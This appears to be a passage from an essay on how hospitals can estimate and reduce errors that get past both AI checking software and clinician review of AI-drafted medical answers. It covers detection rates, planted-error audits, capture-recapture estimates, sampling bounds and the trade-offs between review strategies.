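### From claims to answers

Suppose an answer makes twelve claims and each has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all twelve are right with probability 0.99¹², or about 89%, so roughly one answer in nine contains a false claim. For 99% of answers to be entirely correct, each claim would need a 99.92% chance of being right.

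But errors often cluster, as they did in the SourceCheckup audit, and this lowers the share of faulty answers. With 12 claims per answer, 99% accuracy means 12 false claims per 100 answers. These make 12% of answers faulty if each is in a different answer, but only 1% if they are all in the same one. A developer who knows the accuracy of individual claims therefore still has to count the faulty answers. Neither measure includes omissions, because a missing warning isn't a claim.

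### Errors that pass both checks

Let *p* be the share of answers with an error, *a* the software's detection rate, and *h* the clinicians' detection rate on the errors the software missed. The residual error is then *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

In the illustration, 500 of 10,000 answers contain an error, so *p* is 5%. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reported a similar rate, with 19 of 356 AI-drafted notes (5.3%) containing an error that risked serious harm. If the software detects 80% of the errors, it misses 100. If clinicians catch 60% of those, 40 remain, a residual error of 0.4%. If they catch 16%, about the rate for junior clinicians in one experiment, 84 remain.

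Both values of *h* could describe the same clinicians. Suppose 400 of the errors are easy and 100 are hard. The software catches all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, while clinicians catch 71% of the easy ones and 16% of the hard ones. If a hospital tested the clinicians on all 500, they would catch 284 + 16 = 300, or 60%. The hospital would put 60% into the formula and expect 40 remaining errors, but there would be 84.

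*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the general formula for two checkers who work separately. The chance that both miss an error is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates, which measures how far the two find the same cases difficult. Here the product is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the covariance is 0.088. Both checkers therefore miss 84 of the 500 errors, with the product accounting for 40 and the covariance for 44.

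The covariance can also be negative, if the software is best at catching the errors that clinicians find hard. A program that caught all 100 hard errors but only half of the easy ones would have a detection rate of 60%. It would pass 200 easy errors, and clinicians would miss 29% of those, or 58. The pipeline would therefore be safer with this program than with the one that has the higher detection rate.

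Strigini and colleagues show something similar with invented but realistic numbers for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Readers using the software missed 18.9% of cancers. When the software missed a tenth as many of the easy cancers, which made up 90% of the total, the readers' miss rate fell only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowered it to 17.1%. Even perfect software would have left it at 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismissed a cancer that the software had marked.

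### Ignored warnings and new mistakes

The short formula assumes that clinicians correct every error the software flags and never make a correct answer wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-aid payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of flagged errors. At that rate, 80 of the 400 flagged errors in the illustration would remain, so one total would rise from 40 to 120 and the other from 84 to 164.

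Corrections can also add errors. *KLEAR* (2026) describes 301 Korean test questions that had passed every automated check. Human annotators found defects in 49 of them. Human-guided revision repaired 35, but 8 of the other 14 failed because the revision introduced a new fault.

Let *c* be the share of flagged errors that clinicians correct and *d* the share of sound answers they spoil. The fuller formula is

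residual error = *p*[*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)] + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With *c* at 80%, *h* at 60% and *d* at an invented 1%, the result is 2.15%, or 215 faulty answers, compared with 40 from the short formula. A hospital that measures only how many errors its clinicians find could therefore underestimate the number of faulty answers by a factor of five.

### False alarms, rare errors and reviewer hours

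Suppose the software also flags 5% of the 9,500 sound answers. Clinicians then receive 475 false alarms along with the 400 real ones, so more than half of the warnings are wrong. If a flagged answer takes six minutes to review and an unflagged one takes two, the flagged answers take about 88 hours and the unflagged ones about 304, for a total of about 392 hours.

The 9,125 unflagged answers contain only 100 errors, or 1.1%, and people are worse at finding rare things. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

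Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 X-rays showing breast cancer and 50 without cancer to the radiologists' ordinary work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, and reading X-rays is different from reading text. But software that removes most of the errors could plausibly make clinicians worse at finding the rest.

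Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that checking less can be rational. In the model, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes. A reviewer who wants to minimize total time should stop checking once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that level, better drafts reduce checking time but not risk, because about the same share of answers still goes out with an error. If 1.1% of drafts were faulty, the reviewer would spend 1.3 minutes per answer and find only 23% of the errors. The harm of a patient's death isn't measured in minutes, however, and giving more weight to each escaped error would justify much more checking.

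### Measuring detection with planted errors

A hospital can measure *h* by planting errors in its ordinary drafts. Evans and colleagues suggest their method could become a routine audit. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Scores on the planted threats predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. Scores needed about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the paper's formula, a reliability of 0.9, which is preferable if a score can affect someone's job, takes nearly 400 tests. The airport put threats into 2.9% of images. At that rate, a clinician would have to review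 about 3,400 answers to see 100 planted errors.

A hospital needs far fewer tests per person to measure the team's average. If the team catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for *h* is roughly 50% to 70%. In the illustration, 30 to 50 of the errors that pass the software would then remain.

The planted errors have to be ones the software has already missed. If the hospital includes errors the software would have caught, it will measure the 60% in the example above instead of the 16%.

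They should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and hospitals would face the same uncertainty.

Testing reviewers with planted errors can change what they notice. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. Adding extra trials with known targets helped them find the rare letters, but the benefit depended on how often the extra trials had shown that letter. If a hospital planted only wrong doses, its clinicians might get better at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing a missing warning.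 The measured *h* would then be too high for the kinds of error the hospital hadn't planted.

### Comparing drafts with final answers

Comparing drafts with final records, as Yesil recommends, can give a detection rate for real errors. If specialists find 50 errors in the drafts and 20 of them remain in the final versions, the clinicians removed 60%.

The specialists can't treat every edit as a correction. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina et al., 2026) cites a study in which an AI and human staff extracted data on hospital quality. The AI was right in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed.

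The specialists will miss errors too. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians caught only about a quarter of the faulty notes, and their findings would have made the system look much safer than it was.

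### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 20, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 30 errors are 60% of the total, there are 50. The reviewers found 38 different errors between them, so they both missed about 12.

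The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate for proofreaders in the 1970s. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) gives the total as approximately *ab*/*c*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers each person found and *c* is the number both found. (These letters are unrelated to the detection rates above.) *Proofreading Mistakes* (Weisstein) gives the number both missed as (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*, which here is 18 × 8/12, or 12.

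The estimate assumes that one reviewer is no more likely to find an error if the other found it. Reviewers usually notice the same obvious errors and miss the same difficult ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Suppose the answers also lack 30 necessary warnings that neither reviewer would think of. The true total is then 80, but neither reviewer's list changes, so the estimate is still 50.

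Adding reviewers helps somewhat, but it can't reveal an error that all of them miss. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested capture-recapture estimates on software documents and found that with fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough and the estimated defect totals were substantially too low.

In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) measured errors of this kind outside medicine. Four language models searched 15,600 company reports for numerical limits in loan agreements. Gun estimates that about one in eight of the reports that stated a limit were missed by all four models. In a separate test of twelve other models, both models in a typical pair disagreed with a reference reader 5.5 times as often as they would have if their disagreements had been independent.

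Gun found the shared misses by giving a sample of the reports to two different models, which read them in full instead of only the passages that software had selected. The new models found a limit in 16 of 220 reports in which all four original models had found nothing. All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as the rule for which passages they received. A hospital could look for shared misses by giving a sample of approved answers to specialists who have the whole patient record and plenty of time.

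### How much a clean sample can prove

If a random sample of 300 answers contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule to surgeons who have never had a particular complication. After *n* cases without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate is about 3/*n*.

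An error rate of 1% means 100 errors in 10,000 answers. The software passed that many in the illustration, so finding no errors in a sample of 300 wouldn't show that clinician review had removed any of them. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need a sample of 3,000 answers with no errors.

The rule also assumes that the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they recognize only a share *s* of faulty answers, the limit becomes 3/(*ns*). The clinicians in the vendor's preprint may have recognized about a quarter. At that share, auditors who found no errors in 300 answers could rule out only error rates above 4%.

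*Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is a trial protocol for a system that answers heart patients' questions. The team plans to have two clinical experts review a random 20% of answers every week. Researchers will also read every conversation daily, and the team will update the system each week to fix the errors found. Each update can change the error rate, so the team can't assume that the weekly samples all measure the same system.

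### When a measurement stops being valid

Replacing the model can change every term in the formula, partly because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to detect. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI tools that write clinical notes, describes verification as a moving target partly for this reason. The hospital would have to measure *p*, *a* and *h* again, using errors typical of the new model.

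An approved answer can become wrong as soon as a guideline changes, even if no one made a mistake. If 60 of the 10,000 answers in the illustration gave a dose that a new guideline withdrew, the number of errors in the bank would rise from 40 to about 100.

A pipeline's error rate depends on the mix of questions, even if the software and the reviewers stay the same. In Strigini and colleagues' example, readers missed 23.5% of cancers when a fifth of the cancers were difficult and 18.9% when a tenth were. A hospital that tested its pipeline on common conditions should therefore expect a higher error rate when it extends the service to rare ones.

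A heavier workload lowers *h*. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for airport security, reports a study in which screeners with a high workload detected fewer planted threats after ten minutes. Detection fell by 2% at first, then declined faster as the shift went on. A hospital should plant its errors at the end of a busy clinic as well as at the beginning.

### Full review, risk-based review and sampling

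The table below compares ways of using clinicians' time in the same illustration. In every row, clinicians review the 875 flagged answers and correct all the real errors among them. The third row assumes that the hospital can pick out the riskiest fifth of the unflagged answers, such as those about doses in kidney disease, and that this fifth contains half of the 100 errors. The table leaves out errors that clinicians introduce.

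| Answers that clinicians review | Hours | Errors left if *h* is 60% | Errors left if *h* is 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers only | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged answers and a random 300 others | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Flagged answers and the riskiest fifth of the others | 148 | 70 | 92 |
| All answers | 392 | 40 | 84 |

Full review leaves the fewest errors but takes the most time. Compared with reviewing only flagged answers, it takes about 5 more hours for each extra error it removes if *h* is 60%, and 19 if *h* is 16%. Risk-based review takes about 2 and 8 more hours, respectively. It would take as long per error as full review if the fifth of answers the hospital judged riskiest contained only a fifth of the errors.

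Spending longer on each answer might help more than the table suggests. In Lijo's model, a clinician would find the same share of the remaining errors in each further two minutes. A clinician who finds 60% of the errors in the first two minutes would find 84% in four, leaving 16 errors instead of 40. But more time won't help a clinician who doesn't know the rule that the answer breaks.

Random sampling measures the error rate, including among answers that nobody considered risky, so a hospital that uses risk-based review needs a random sample as well. The sampling itself removes almost no errors.

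The food-aid simulation supports combining AI flagging with ordinary review. With a lowered AI detection rate, 17 jurisdictions could reach the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 could reach it by adding ordinary review. When the AI caught every error it could in principle find, the numbers were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review helped more than perfecting the AI because people could also find types of errors that the AI couldn't. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, however, and may not hold for medical answers.

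For live advice about doses or urgent symptoms, full review seems worth the clinicians' time if *h* is reasonably high. For low-risk questions, their time would probably be better spent reviewing the flagged and risky answers plus a random sample. If *h* turns out to be 16%, the hospital should first improve the review itself, for example by showing the patient's record beside the draft.

### What can be guaranteed

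Software can guarantee a few properties of every answer, because it can test them completely and block any answer that fails. A hospital can only estimate the other properties, and it cannot estimate some of them well.

| | Properties |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed outright | Every quotation appears word for word in the stored source. Every cited document belongs to the approved collection. Someone recorded a review before release. |
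| Only estimated | The share of quotations that support their claims. The detection rates of the software and the clinicians. The share of released answers with a recognizable error. |
| Neither | That the reviewer thought about the answer. That no answer contains an error of a kind that every checker misses. That a particular answer is right and complete for a particular patient. |

Even the outright guarantees have drawbacks. In Gun's study, all four models correctly found a loan condition in a sentence that ran across two pages. Their quotations left out the page number and header between the two halves, so the exact-match rule discarded all four findings. Such a rule keeps out invented quotations but also rejects some true claims. A recorded review proves only that someone using the reviewer's account clicked the button.

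An estimate should state the conditions under which it holds. If a hospital's auditors find no errors in 300 answers its current model gave to one kind of question in March, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the model's answers to such questions that month contained an error the auditors could recognize. It can't promise "99% accurate answers", because the auditors may have missed errors and the questions may be different in April.

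A low error rate does not show that a particular answer is safe. If the pipeline releases 40 faulty answers in 10,000, the average risk of receiving one is 0.4%, but the risk for the man on metformin may be well above that because he has reduced kidney function and an upcoming scan.
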